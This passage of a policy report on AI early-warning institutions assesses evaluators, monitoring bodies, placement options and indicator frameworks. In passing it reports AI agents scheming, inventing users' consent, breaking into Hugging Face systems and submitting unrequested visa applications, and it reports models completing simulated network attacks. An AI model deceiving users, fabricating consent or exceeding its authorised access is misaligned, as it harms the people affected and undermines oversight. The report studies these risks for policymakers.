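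The revision leaves much less time to prepare defenses. Growing from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes almost five doublings, which is about 39 months at 8 months per doubling but only about 23 at 4.7. A department that had drawn up a three-year plan from the November estimate would have found in February that it had about 16 fewer months than expected. After the two new models, even the shorter period looked optimistic.

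The February estimate was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also analyzed data from METR, an American non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. The results for the two new models are harder to interpret because the test had few tasks that were difficult enough. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, the longest took twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, the success rates were so high that the institute couldn't calculate a time horizon.

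The institute also used two "cyber ranges," simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved the second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a well-guarded bank.

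The Trends Report made the first estimate public, and trade publications such as DIGIT repeated it. The February estimate stayed internal until the institute disclosed it in May, after newer results had overtaken it. The institute did not name any outsiders who had seen it before then. If ministers and cyber officials received it in February, they had three months' private notice of a much faster trend. If they didn't, the institute kept to itself a finding that should have changed their plans. A warning unit would log the delivery and name the recipient as a matter of basic procedure.

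The May finding came as a blog post. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told reporters that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected," in remarks that longform.social reposted. The press had already treated the institute's evaluation of an earlier version of Mythos Preview as an alarm. Computing used the word "warns" in its headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. So the information reached a minister, businesses and readers of technology news, but it is difficult to tell who was supposed to act on it.

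The most visible practical step was advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which works with AISI. The centre publishes guidance for businesses and had recently explained how to use AI models to find vulnerabilities. AISI mentioned the guidance in its post but didn't claim that the revised trend had prompted it. A causal link is plausible because the two bodies work together, but the timing alone can't establish one.

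As a warning, the post explains very well what changed and how certain the institute was. It also urges organizations to invest in basic security now. But it gives no odds of a specific danger materializing by a specific date, and the institute stresses that its curve is not a prediction. This is scientifically proper, but it makes the institute hard to score. Officials have to plan for next year and will probably extend the curve anyway. It would have been more useful for the institute to say in November how far a new model would have to exceed the trend before the institute abandoned that trend, and whom it would then call.

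### China's call for early warning

China's leaders have asked for a warning system more explicitly than most governments. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of top officials, held a study session on AI, where Xi Jinping called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

In September 2025 Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued a second version of the national *AI Safety Governance Framework*, with more attention to loss of control. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a more detailed framework with "red lines" that developers should never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as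 early warning indicators. That November, Concordia AI launched a platform that regularly tests Chinese and foreign models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

These are an instruction, a law, some guidance and a testing project. An outsider can't easily tell whether a ministry has connected them to a desk that receives reports and alerts the leadership. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Chinese regulators have long used monitoring to control online content. A Chinese early warning system might therefore spend much of its time on fraud, rumors and political speech, and little on frontier capabilities.

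### Bodies outside government

METR contributes a trend and a forecast that others can check. In March 2025 it reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It projected that agents would complete month-long tasks within five years if the trend continued. It also gives governments a second opinion, as AISI's comparison shows, though METR's current tasks are too short to measure the strongest models well.

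METR sometimes gets confidential access to models, on terms it has to negotiate. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this condition, but no government would accept it for a warning officer.

Epoch AI, a research institute, comes closest to monitoring the physical buildup for AI. Its staff estimate how much computing power goes into notable models, track the construction of large data centers through satellite images and permits, and record how models score on common tests. They publish the data and sometimes forecasts. Almost all of the data comes from public sources, so it leaves out recent findings that companies haven't published.

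The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news articles for AI incidents. It also records hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. Because the monitor relies on news coverage, its count can rise when newspapers become more interested in AI, even if the danger hasn't changed, and it misses events that companies keep quiet.

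The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looks for a narrower kind of event, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users don't share. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) proposes finding real cases in open sources, because laboratory tests may produce behavior that never occurs in ordinary use and cannot detect a real incident while it is happening.

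The Centre now does this work through a Loss of Control Observatory. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, and 1,664 in total by August, according to *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned web summary. In some incidents, agents invented a user's consent. The summary is weak evidence for the exact numbers, and even if they are correct, the increase could mean that agents behave worse, that twice as many people use them, or that users have become more willing to post complaints. To tell these explanations apart, the Observatory would have to divide its count by the amount of use, which only the companies know. Its individual cases may be more useful than its totals, since analysts can use them to test whether a proposed indicator ever appears before trouble.

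The International AI Safety Report has the widest official backing. Governments commissioned it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the international group of experts who write it. They review published research and avoid recommending policies. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in between because the writers thought a year was too long to wait.

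Ministers can use an annual review to decide which dangers to treat as warning problems, but it can't replace continuous monitoring. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want people to follow several indicators in real time, somewhat as traders follow markets. Language models largely drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction.

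The United Nations now has a separate scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members and Bengio as a co-chair. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, dated 21 September, the panel announced its assessment of the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had come together in a real system. The panel worked quickly for an international committee and showed that an expert body can work faster than a yearly cycle, but it explained the break-in after it happened. A warning unit would have watched for each condition separately and issued a warning when two of them were present.

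### How the bodies score

In the table, "partly" means a body does something similar, but less firmly than a warning unit would need to. For example, it may inform officials without having a duty to warn them. "Unclear" means an outsider can't tell.

| Body | Mandate to warn | Continuous watch | Indicator list | Non-public information | Authority to alert | Fixed route | Scorable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
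| UK AI Security Institute | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, by agreement | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, by agreement | No | Partly | No |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, by legal request | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office | Not yet |
| China's early warning system | Yes, in principle | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
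| METR | No | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |
| Epoch AI | No | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Yes |
| OECD incident monitor | No | Yes, automated | No | No | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes, to sponsoring governments | Partly |
| Loss of Control Observatory | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

Some of these ratings are debatable. One could give AISI a "yes" for its route to decision-makers while Leung holds both posts, or mark the EU down because its alerts go to a regulator and need not reach a head of government. The indicator column is more clear-cut. No government body in the table has published a list that links particular signs to particular dangers and said what it will do when those signs appear. Many of the bodies do measure things that could serve as indicators, and the Chinese researchers' yellow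 lines come close to such a list.

These bodies also have different strengths. The EU has the legal power to issue alerts, while Britain examines the models more closely. METR and Epoch AI have the clearest public records but no official standing. Regular contact among these groups could create most of a warning unit, but at present a finding can pass through several of them without anyone having to decide whether it warrants a warning.

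### Whether evaluators can warn

Skeptics doubt that evaluators could ever serve as warning analysts, who are supposed to look for threats even where no one has invited them to look. An evaluator tests the model it is given, at a time the developer chooses, for the dangers its tests cover.

AISI had already published its results for Mythos Preview when it received a newer version, which performed better and completed a range that no model had completed before. The institute observed that capabilities can jump without a new release. If the developer had not supplied the newer version, the government's best estimate would have been out of date, and its evaluators would have had no way of knowing. Testing finished models also gives no notice of theft, and very little about a foreign programme that only uses its models internally. Sarma and colleagues think that companies are best placed to measure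 how far AI is speeding up AI research, and that outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

Dependence on companies' goodwill may do more damage than the gaps in testing. A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can delay it next time, or offer a less capable version of the model. Evaluators need that access to do their work, so they may word their findings more mildly without being threatened or asked. The EU can compel companies to answer questions, which helps, but a regulator that relies on a company's description of its own model still has this problem.

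The argument for using evaluators as a warning unit is that they understand the test results. The longest task in AISI's suite took twelve hours, and the evaluators knew that this was a limit of the test. An intelligence officer could easily have concluded that the new models were limited to about twelve hours of work. The evaluators also knew that a cap on tokens had made the models look weaker than they were, and that six long tasks were too few for a precise estimate. An ordinary intelligence unit would struggle to find these details, which determine whether a warning is sound. It would also struggle to hire people who could, given the salaries and slow security checks that the National Academies described.

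Evaluators have the expertise to interpret the evidence, but that doesn't make them the right people to decide when to alert a minister, and they can't interpret evidence they haven't been shown. A sensible arrangement would have evaluators judge what a result means and a warning officer, with other sources of information, decide whether to raise the alarm. Someone other than the evaluators would then sign the alert, which might slightly protect the evaluators' relationship with developers, although a company could usually guess the source.

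## Where to place the unit and who should lead it

The institution that employs the warning officer and the analysts determines which secrets they can see, whether they can hire people who understand AI, who can press them to keep quiet, and how quickly their warnings reach someone with power. Current proposals would place the unit in the intelligence services, a civilian technical institute, a council at the centre of government, or an international observatory.

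### The intelligence services

The United States has already given its intelligence services part of this work. Under Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, helps judge which models have dangerous cyber capabilities. It does this through classified tests with the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The order also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to such models before release, but they can refuse.

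An intelligence service can compare test results with secrets that civilian evaluators never see. If tests show that a model is good at attacking power grids, and the NSA knows that a foreign service is trying to break into the company that built it, each fact makes the other more urgent. Intelligence services also have staff on duty overnight and regularly brief the head of government.

They can also warn in public. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models capable of serious cyberattacks were only months from being widely available. The partners named a specific danger and said roughly how long defenders had, which is more than most official statements about AI do. But "months" has no end date, so nobody can say when the warning would have proved wrong. Outside experts also objected that the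 models did not pose a wholly new threat, and the agencies conceded that their main advice, such as patching software faster, was familiar.

Intelligence agencies would find it harder to get the technical skill, for the reasons the National Academies gave. Secrecy also limits who can use a warning. A hospital's computer manager can't act on a classified report, and an outside scientist can't check it.

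### A civilian technical institute

The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The center agreed to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands*. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the department's voluntary reviews have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Adding a warning unit there would be fairly cheap because people who can interpret the evidence already work there.

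However, the desk would depend on intelligence agencies for information about foreign programmes and theft. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so a director who thought an American model was dangerous would have to send the warning through superiors who have reasons to soften it. Congress could reduce this pressure by giving the director a fixed term and a legal right to warn the President directly.

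### A council at the centre of government

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article published in the Oman Observer in August 2026, proposes a weekly AI risks council. It ran there without a byline, but the writer mentions leading CISA from 2021 to 2025, which identifies her as Jen Easterly. She had already called AI the biggest issue of the century in 2023, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Easterly Voices Urgent Need to Set AI Regulatory Landscape*.

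Easterly wants technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to meet the government's top intelligence and security officials every week. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of openly published models and foreign developers, and then ask, "What is the most dangerous plausible story these signals could be telling us?" Each meeting would produce a classified assessment setting out the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in knowledge and ways to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official with authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response and take the most serious risks to the President.

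This is close to a complete warning unit, and Easterly thinks it would need no new agency or law. But like the old Watch Committee, a weekly council could settle on compromise wording. Company executives could make that problem worse, since an OpenAI executive might help write the assessment of an OpenAI model. Easterly answers that CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative persuaded fierce competitors to share sensitive information, though she admits it was imperfect and hard. That experience is relevant, but companies usually find it easier to share news of attackers who threaten them all than of their own failures. The council could let companies present evidence and answer questions, then have officials write the judgment without them.

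A weekly meeting is also too slow for some incidents. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions inside Hugging Face's systems before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realize for several days that its agents were responsible. Such an attack can begin and end between two meetings, so the council would still need a duty desk.

Gladstone AI, an American company, proposed a more permanent body in its 2024 action plan, *Defense in Depth*, which the State Department commissioned but did not endorse. The plan called for an AI Observatory that would draw on several government departments to evaluate threats from advanced AI and share information about them. It separately recommended an early-warning framework for AI incidents. The two ideas belong together, because a list of warning signs is of little use unless someone is responsible for checking it, and an observatory can easily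 become another research office without such a list.

### An international observatory

The Millennium Project, an international think tank that studies the future, wants a Global AGI Observatory to detect early warning signs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2025 an expert panel chaired by the project's director, Jerome Glenn, recommended such an observatory to a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. Emerj's *AGI Governance* describes the proposal as a longer-term step, along with international safety certification and a UN convention. The project's immediate priorities are a licensing law in the United States and a General Assembly session on AGI.

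An observatory of this kind could warn countries that have no frontier companies and no seat in the main discussions. It would also have less reason than a national unit to play down danger from its host country's industry. But companies and intelligence services would be reluctant to share secrets with an office whose staff included citizens of rival states. International nuclear inspectors got their access through agreements that took years to negotiate, and they mostly look for physical material. An AI observatory could start more modestly by publishing a common list of indicators and passing on the warnings that national units were willing to share.

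| Home | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | Strong on foreign programmes and theft; company models by agreement | Hard to recruit | Few commercial ties, but answer to the government of the day | Fast, with desks already staffed at night |
| Civilian institute | Strong on models before release; weak on foreign secrets | Strongest | Depends on its department and on companies' goodwill | Tied to companies' release schedules |
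| Central council | Potentially the widest | Borrowed from companies and agencies | Exposed to politics, and to companies if they help write judgments | Short route to the leader, but slow between meetings |
| International observatory | Mostly public information | Could recruit worldwide | Least tied to any one government | Probably slow |

No organization is strong on every criterion, so one should lead and others should supply it with material. The centre of government seems the best place for the warning officer, who could request material from both the intelligence services and the institute and take the result directly to the head of government. But people who work close to a head of government quickly learn what that person would prefer to hear, so the officer would need more legal protection there than anywhere else.

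### One warning officer or everyone's job

The arguments over the American warning post included opponents' fear that it would lead other analysts to neglect warning and supporters' fear that nobody would be responsible for a failure without it.

Those who want every analyst to share the task of warning argue that specialists know their subjects best. A separate warning officer has to second-guess them with less knowledge, and may annoy them enough that they stop passing on their doubts. The officer also has a reason to warn too often, since missing an attack is more likely to end a career than raising a false alarm. Readers then learn to discount the warnings.

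Supporters of a single officer reply that specialists get attached to their own judgments. An analyst who has said for a year that something is unlikely will be slow to see that it has become likely. Each specialist also sees only part of the evidence and can assume that somebody else is combining it.

Easterly opens her case with the attacks of September 11, 2001. One report had noted a suspicious number of people of interest at Arizona flight schools, and separate intelligence showed that two known Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Nobody combined these facts in time. The United States already had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 2001, and George Tenet, who ran the CIA, recalled that the system was "blinking red." The example therefore seems to support a central officer only if that officer also has access to domestic reports and the authority to make somebody respond.

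Another of her examples, the Challenger space shuttle, is less favorable to the idea of shared responsibility. Engineers at a contractor warned in 1986 that cold weather could damage the shuttle's seals, as a shared duty to warn would require, but the launch went ahead.

The warning task is harder to share in frontier AI because the specialists work for competing companies, a Commerce Department institute, several intelligence agencies and outside research groups. Even when they all notice something, they have no common superior to reconcile their reports.

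Washington faced a small version of this problem in November 2026, when computer failures hit airlines, banks and Microsoft's email service. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, citing an industry contact he would not name, suggested that new AI running on old systems might be the cause. It also reports that a day earlier, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had ruled out any role for his department's AI planning platform in the halt to air traffic, which investigators traced to a router upgrade in Arkansas. Microsoft blamed its own network upgrade. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, instead attributed outages to patches that companies were rushing out to fix flaws AI had found.

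These explanations may not all conflict, since different systems can fail for different reasons. A warning officer might not have known the answer that week either, but could have told the President which explanation had evidence and what investigators still needed to check.

The 1979 charter's compromise therefore suits AI better than either extreme. Evaluators, intelligence analysts and company safety staff would all have to report worrying signs, and one officer would have to combine their reports and deliver the warning. The government could appoint a deputy from a different profession and give the officer a fixed term so that the work doesn't depend on one personality. Evaluators who disagreed with the officer could attach their dissent to the warning.

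### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has put an intelligence chief in charge of its AI policy, though it hasn't created a warning unit. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force would coordinate federal work to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It would report to Trump and his chief of staff.

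Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later led federal prosecutors in Manhattan. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as outside participants.

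The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This began a 120-day period, so the report to the President should be due around 12 February 2027. The report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. Members also asked the President's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

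The leaders then divided the work, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, took charge of a group on the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement that AI companies had signed in September. Michael took on a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, and Kupor planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries.

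Administration officials have given several reasons for working this way. Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. He and others also think outside audits and reports to company boards will have force because false statements could violate securities law. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, as he says they do in financial regulation. Centralizing the work also helps because Trump's advisers disagree about oversight and several departments had been making AI policy separately. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found that people in Washington had given Clayton mostly positive reviews.

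In some ways the Force looks like a warning unit. Its chair is a senior official who can see secret intelligence and talk to the President. It brings companies and security agencies together, and Michael's reporting system is supposed to give the government early notice of trouble. Few bodies that test models or count incidents have comparable access to a head of government.

The rest looks more like a policy commission. Its members run departments and can't spend their days reading incident reports. The published accounts of its charter describe no duty to warn, no list of indicators and no analysts on watch. Its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, reached it after the event. The charter calls for plans to respond to AI threats and for better ways to do so under existing law. This work is useful, but another body would have to detect the threats first.

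On 18 November, senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton to warn that AI-enabled cyber threats were growing faster than the country's defenses. They had already written in October to ask for a national strategy. It is normal for senators to write such letters, but Clayton was the official best placed to warn Congress. He did publicly predict more outages, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*, but he gave no odds or date.

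The arrangements also depend heavily on individuals. Cairncross lost his job about five weeks after the Force's first meeting, and by then Stephen Miller had replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff. Trump nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed Cairncross, but she could not take the post until the Senate confirmed her. Clayton therefore became acting cyber director on 23 November, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

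For now, Clayton runs the intelligence community, the Force and the White House cyber office. Combining the jobs could help him connect a foreign hacking campaign with a new AI capability and get a response. But he now advises the President on cyber policy while overseeing the agencies that would report whether the policy is failing. He would also have to divide his time between AI warnings and wars, spies and software outages. The appointment is supposed to be temporary, and a warning unit should not copy this arrangement.

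Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Her criticism seems fair, at least about warning. A task force can design a warning unit in 120 days, but a later president or chief of staff can close the unit if it has no basis in law.

### A mandate to stay ahead

Clayton argues that keeping the lead is itself a safety measure, because falling behind would add to the risks from adversaries. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, in remarks quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. The argument has some merit, because if American companies reach a dangerous capability first, the government can study it and prepare defenses before a hostile state has it.

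But a lead provides extra time only if someone is willing to let the lead shrink. A warning about an American model may result in more testing, a later release or a pause in training, any of which could reduce the lead. An official responsible for both maintaining the lead and issuing warnings would therefore face a conflict when warning about American models, but not when warning about foreign ones. Over time, the official could become too quick to report foreign dangers and too slow to report domestic ones, without intending to mislead anyone.

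On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the accord. The White House said afterwards that officials and companies had reaffirmed a government assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat," according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The assessment may well be right, but AI companies had made the discoveries, and readers cannot tell how far the companies' interests or the administration's wish to stay ahead influenced the wording. The same conclusion could be more credible coming from an independent warning officer.

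The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Separating warning from AI policy would be simpler, because a warning officer doesn't need regulatory power. The Force could continue to pursue American leadership while the officer reported separately to the President and had no say in promoting the industry.

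### The privacy objection

Americans had reasons to worry about an intelligence chief overseeing domestic companies even before AI. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and internal security functions. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about "United States persons," a category that includes most companies incorporated in the country. These restrictions therefore protect AI companies as well as their American users.

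AI companies hold records of conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages, politics and legal troubles. A warning unit does not need to read most of these. But if it investigates whether someone used a model to plan an attack, it may reasonably ask for that conversation, and then for similar ones. Many such requests could give intelligence officers information about people's private lives that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain.

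Information that companies provide for warning could also end up in a prosecution. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, with members from the FBI. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. A company might reasonably wonder whether prosecutors will read its report of a near miss, and disclose less as a result.

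The objection has limits. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates agencies and can't arrest anybody, and the law requires his office to have a civil liberties officer. The Force must also address civil liberties in its report. An intelligence chief is well placed to judge a foreign threat to an AI company. But he doesn't need raw company records for any of this. The civilian institute could receive them, remove users' personal details and pass on only a description of what the model did. The unit could then ask for a user's identity under the same legal rules as in any other investigation.

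Keeping fewer records would also limit the damage from theft. Stanciuc reports that hackers breached an unclassified system used by the CIA and Clayton's office, probably with an AI hacking tool. Classified material was not at risk, according to people familiar with the breach, but a warning unit holding secrets from every frontier company would be an attractive target.

### Staff and cost

Neither Easterly's article nor the published accounts of the Force give budget or staff numbers. The Cold War offices, which had staffs of 10 and 25, provide a rough guide to staff size.

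A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or five or six after allowing for leave and training. A ten-person unit that did this itself would have only four or five people left for analysis. It could instead ask an existing watch office to take calls at night and wake an AI specialist when necessary. This would work if the duty officers had a short list of events for which they should always wake the specialist.

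A unit of 25 people would cost about $7.5 million a year, assuming each employee cost $300,000 in pay, benefits and office space. This estimate leaves out model testing, secure computers and intelligence collection, which existing agencies would have to provide. Salaries could be a bigger problem than the total budget, since frontier companies can pay a good researcher far more than a government normally can. Short postings from the civilian institute would help if the institute could spare the people and the intelligence services could clear them quickly enough.

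## Linking indicators to scenarios of AI progress

Once a warning unit has staff and a place in government, its analysts have to decide what to look for. A higher test score or a bigger data center can be consistent with several very different futures. Analysts will interpret such developments more consistently if they have described those futures in advance and agreed which signs would indicate each one.

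### From scenarios to signs

Analysts first write a few scenarios that would call for different responses from officials. In a fast scenario, AI systems might take over most AI research and improve dramatically within a year. In a steady one, models would improve at about the recent pace, and in a stall, bigger models would stop getting much better. Sarma and colleagues describe three schools of expert opinion that could also serve as starting points. One expects larger versions of today's models to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, another thinks AGI will require new methods, and a third expects even very capable AI to change the economy slowly.

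The analysts then ask what they would see early in one scenario and not in the others. Companies would spend heavily on chips in both the fast and the steady scenario, and probably for the first year of a stall too, because they order chips long before they know how well the next model will work. Rising chip orders would therefore do little to help analysts tell the scenarios apart. If a company doubled its research output without hiring people or buying chips, that would be much harder to explain in the steady scenario. Analysts should also list signs that would count against the fast scenario, because otherwise their indicators could only make it look more likely.

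Next they decide how to measure each sign. "AI does most of the research" is useless as an indicator until someone specifies which research counts, how to measure "most", and whose records to use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) grew out of a September 2025 meeting on advanced AI in the US Capitol, attended by about 80 people from government, industry and research. It recommends signposts based on practical abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, instead of academic tests. These abilities are better subjects for indicators, but they still need definitions and thresholds.

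Finally, each sign needs a schedule and a named person to check it. Data center construction changes slowly enough to check quarterly. Tests should be repeated for each major version of a model, including unreleased ones, since AISI found a large difference between two versions of the same model. The checker should record the date and result even when nothing has changed, so that people can tell a year later whether the sign was absent or nobody checked.

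### RAND's indicator table

Sarma and colleagues' RAND report from early 2026 contains a worked example of such a list. It links five groups of indicators to three disputes among experts, so that each new result bears on one of those disputes.

One dispute is over how far present methods will scale. Optimists point out that models have improved predictably as developers used more computing power and data. Skeptics reply that models still fail on unfamiliar problems, and that developers may run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. If those models also improved at tasks unlike anything in their training, the optimists' case would be considerably stronger.

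Experts also disagree about how fast AI will spread through the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Both sides can explain today's mix of rapid adoption and small economic effects, so the dispute may be hard to settle with gradually accumulating evidence.

For warning, the most important dispute is over how quickly AI capabilities could accelerate. Some experts think that if AI systems took over AI research, years of progress might happen in months, perhaps inside a company before outsiders noticed. Others expect a more gradual acceleration that the public could observe, and some think shortages of hardware, data or ideas would keep progress slow even if AI did the research. The share of AI research done by AI is the most direct evidence available, but a company may need more automation just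 to maintain its pace as research problems get harder, so analysts also have to measure what the research produces.

The table's first row covers fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems unlike those in the training data. Analysts would watch scores on tests designed so that memorization doesn't help, for evidence of whether current methods are sufficient. The table describes models in early 2026 as well below expert level on two such tests, ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). Another chapter of the same report gives a February score of roughly 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

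The indicators of research automation are the share of AI research and engineering tasks that AI substantially automates and AI's contribution to new research directions. Both help in estimating how fast AI capabilities could accelerate. In early 2026, companies reported large gains in programming and research productivity, while people still chose the research strategy and came up with the new hypotheses.

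The table's recommended indicators of economic usefulness are productivity among workers of different skill levels, adoption beyond small trials, and national statistics. These indicators help in judging how fast AI spreads. Adoption can rise without much visible benefit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

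The line on investment in computing power bears on the scaling dispute because it tracks the cost of training runs and whether models keep improving as that cost rises. Frontier runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion at the time, and runs costing $10 billion might settle the dispute.

The table's bottom row, which is separate from the three disputes, covers sensitive capabilities such as cyberattacks, dangerous biology and autonomous operations. Sarma and colleagues include it because these capabilities matter to national security whichever side is right, and they want the appropriate government agencies to assess them. The table describes models as knowledgeable but limited in carrying out complex operations alone, a description that was out of date after the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

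The entries in the status column were out of date within months, which is a reason for analysts to put a date on each one. The drafting process is another reason to check them. Human reviewers found citations to nonexistent papers, outdated facts and overstated confidence in the language models' drafts, although they checked every reference before publication. The framework itself still seems sound.

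Sarma and colleagues also give two examples of triggers, which are observable events that, by prior agreement, start a review. One is an AI system that can complete several-week software projects on its own. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either event should make planners revise any scenario that assumes slow progress, though Sarma and colleagues caution against tying indicators to automatic responses.

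Whether the 50 percent trigger has been met depends on how AI's contribution is measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic had therefore passed the trigger by share of code, but was only about halfway there by share of work that Claude led. A government that adopted the trigger without choosing a measure could spend months arguing about whether it had been met.

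### Asking forecasters which signs matter

RAND's list reflects its writers' judgment about which signs are informative. Two research groups have tried to choose signs more systematically by asking forecasters.

Georgetown's CSET developed question clusters for Foretell, a public forecasting platform it launched in 2020. Researchers started each cluster with a broad question that would take years to answer and identified the factors likely to determine the answer. They then wrote short-term questions with measurable answers about each factor. Volunteers forecast the answers and could revise their forecasts as news arrived. Several forecasts moving in the same direction would suggest which outcome was becoming more likely.

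For AI, a cluster on accelerating research might include questions about how many days of unaided work an agent will manage by next June, how many researchers the largest companies will employ, and how much computing power they will use for experiments. Analysts can use the forecasts to check regularly whether the scenario is becoming more likely, before it arrives. But if the cluster's designer chose the wrong questions, even accurate forecasts can mislead officials. The platform can score forecasters within months, but it takes years to find out whether the cluster pointed to the right scenario.

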